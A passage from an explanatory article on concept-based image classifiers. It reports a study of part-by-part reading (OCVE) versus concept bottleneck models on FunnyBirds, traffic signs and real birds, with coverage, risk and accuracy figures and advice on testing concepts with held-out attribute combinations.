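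The embeddings clearly distinguished the unfamiliar feet. But in three of the four runs, neither a probe trained on familiar feet nor the label predictor could use this information reliably. In the first run, the embeddings encoded the information more similarly for familiar and unfamiliar feet, and the label predictor used it.

The near-perfect probe scores warrant some caution. The first probe was trained and tested on different robots, but with the same four foot shapes, two pointy and two flat. It could succeed by recognising each shape separately, so its score doesn't show that the embeddings contain a general concept of pointy feet.

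### Reading each part separately

In *What You See Is What You Certify*, Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) tried to stop detectors from inferring one concept from another. Their main test uses FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with five parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Each of its 50 classes has a unique combination of part types. They held out ten classes at a time but kept every part type in the other 40, so the test birds had familiar parts in new combinations.

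Every model received a correct table of the parts that belong to each class, including the held-out classes. A model certified a class if only that class matched all the parts the model reported, and otherwise abstained. A certificate therefore shows that the reported parts identify one class, but not that the model detected them correctly. Coverage is the share of images that receive a certificate, and risk is the share of certificates that name the wrong class.

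In one example, a held-out class differed from a familiar class only in its wing. A CBM that processed the whole image reported the wing that usually accompanied that beak in training, so it certified the familiar class. The researchers' own system, OCVE, reads the parts separately:

1. A network locates each part in the image.
2. The system crops the image around the part and turns everything outside the part grey.
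3. A separate network identifies the part from this crop, so the wing reader doesn't see the beak.
4. If the system can't find a part or has low confidence in the reading, it reports that part as unseen instead of guessing.
5. The system compares the remaining readings with the table of classes.

At first, most of the other models learned to predict parts even when the image did not show them. This put them at a disadvantage because FunnyBirds removes at least one part from about 41 per cent of its training images. Ngo and colleagues therefore retrained several models on visible parts only and used OCVE's part locator to mark missing parts. The table gives percentages for held-out classes, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on familiar classes before retraining.

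| Model | Coverage | Risk | Coverage after retraining | Risk after retraining | Accuracy on familiar classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 46 | 93.3 | 36 | 60.1 | 69.6 |
| CEM | 46 | 94.2 | 37 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| Attribute-prototype model | 29 | 79.4 | 34 | 39.7 | 69.7 |
| Separate readers of the whole image | 32 | 33.0 | 49 | 5.6 | 73.0 |
| Shared image features, pooled by part | 37 | 13.8 | not retrained | not retrained | 59.9 |
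| OCVE | 52 | 0.4 | 52 | 0.5 | 60.5 |

OCVE certified 52 per cent of the images, and only 14 of its 3,274 certificates were wrong. Its coverage could not have been much above two thirds, because missing parts often make it impossible to identify a single class. OCVE was less accurate than the CBM on familiar classes, at 60.5 per cent compared with 69.6 per cent. On complete birds of these classes, the accuracies were 82 and 93 per cent respectively. Ngo and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to errors by the part locator and the readers.

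On familiar classes, the CBM identified each kind of part with 94 to 99 per cent accuracy. On held-out classes, accuracy fell to 81 per cent for wings, 77 per cent for eyes, 72 per cent for beaks and 26 per cent for tails. When the researchers retrained the CBM in the original way, 99.8 per cent of its wrong certificates described a familiar class, so checking the predicted parts against the table did not expose these errors.

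### Evidence that one part affects another

Ngo and colleagues tested the explanation directly by covering one part and checking whether the prediction for another changed. They looked at cases in which the second part was not the type that usually accompanied the first. With the first part visible, the CBM wrongly predicted the usual type in 12 to 16 per cent of these cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 per cent for OCVE. Covering the first part removed about two fifths of these CBM errors.

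This substitution can't explain all the wrong certificates. After retraining, the separate readers of the whole image showed almost no such effect, but their risk was still about 11 times OCVE's. Ngo and colleagues have not established why.

The parts did not need to be completely isolated. Risk was only 0.8 per cent when readers received a crop three times the size of the part, even though this crop contained 2.7 other parts on average. The results therefore support reading a small area around each part, but they don't show that including any other part is harmful.

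Adding new combinations during training helped the CBM less. Pasting parts from one class onto birds from another lowered its risk to 71 per cent, while erasing random parts left it at 93 per cent. The pasted images provided new combinations, so a network may need more than a wider range of combinations in training to learn to recognise each part correctly.

### Traffic signs and real birds

Reading parts separately worked much less well on photographs of traffic signs. It lowered risk from 99.8 to 67 per cent for unseen combinations of features such as frame and pictogram. Most of the remaining errors were misread pictograms, especially rare ones. Separate crops can stop a reader from inferring the pictogram from the frame, but they don't help it recognise a pictogram it has rarely seen.

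On real photographs of 50 held-out bird species, with the systems choosing only among those 50, 17.7 per cent of the separate readers' certificates were wrong, compared with 34.3 per cent for a reader of the whole bird at the same coverage. When the systems could choose among all 200 species without further adjustment, 74 per cent of the separate readers' certificates for held-out species were wrong.

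Ngo and colleagues also tested their readers on Bader and colleagues' altered birds. The separate readers scored the new attribute higher than the species' usual one in 56 per cent of the images, compared with 44 per cent for the whole-bird reader. Most of the improvement was on parts other than the head, where the separate readers managed 72 per cent and the whole-bird reader 53 per cent. On the head, both managed about 33 per cent.

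The head reader predicts 112 attributes from a single crop, so it can still infer one head attribute from another. Dividing the head into five smaller areas raised its score from 33 to 42 per cent, but also added more networks to the system, so the improvement may not come only from separating the attributes.

### Unseen combinations and ambiguous labels

These errors have a different cause from the confusion between pedestrians and red lights, which can persist even if training includes every combination. In FunnyBirds, each class has its own combination of parts, and the annotations identify those parts directly, so misreading a training bird counts as a training error.

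A concept-supervised model can still predict the wrong concepts for attribute combinations that never occur in training. These errors also fit the formal definition of a reasoning shortcut, but they don't come from ambiguous labels, and a correct rule doesn't prevent them.

Concept annotations would expose the driving error, but in FunnyBirds, more annotated images from the same 40 classes would not show whether a detector identifies the wing directly or infers it from the beak. Training the CBM for 30 passes through the data instead of five raised its accuracy on complete birds from familiar classes from 93 to 95 per cent, but its risk on held-out classes stayed above 90 per cent.

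For the robots with unfamiliar feet, correctly identifying the six concepts that describe feet is not enough. The developer also has to add a concept that distinguishes pointy from flat feet.

### Testing concepts on new combinations

A concept score measured on the training distribution can't reveal these substitutions if the same attributes always occur together in the test data. A detector that predicts the wing attribute from the beak matches the annotations in both training and test. The bird detectors in the head-swapping experiment matched most annotations, but the test images showed species from training, so the detectors may have predicted attributes from the species.

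A developer can test for this by leaving some combinations out of training while keeping every individual attribute. The developer should report the concept score on the omitted combinations separately for each concept, because an average could hide a result like the CBM's 26 per cent accuracy on tails. For concepts that are usually absent, the developer also needs to measure how often the model detects them when they are present.

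If the test uses labels, the result also depends on which classes the model can choose from. When models had to choose among only the ten held-out FunnyBirds classes, the CBM was right 68 per cent of the time and OCVE 81 per cent. With all 50 classes available, the CBM was right 9 per cent of the time and OCVE 68 per cent. The restricted test removed the familiar classes that the CBM would otherwise have chosen by mistake.

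Ngo and colleagues also took images in which the visible parts identified a single class, then covered a part so that the remaining parts no longer did. The models should then have abstained, but the CBM still issued a certificate for 60 per cent of these images, compared with 2.3 per cent for OCVE.
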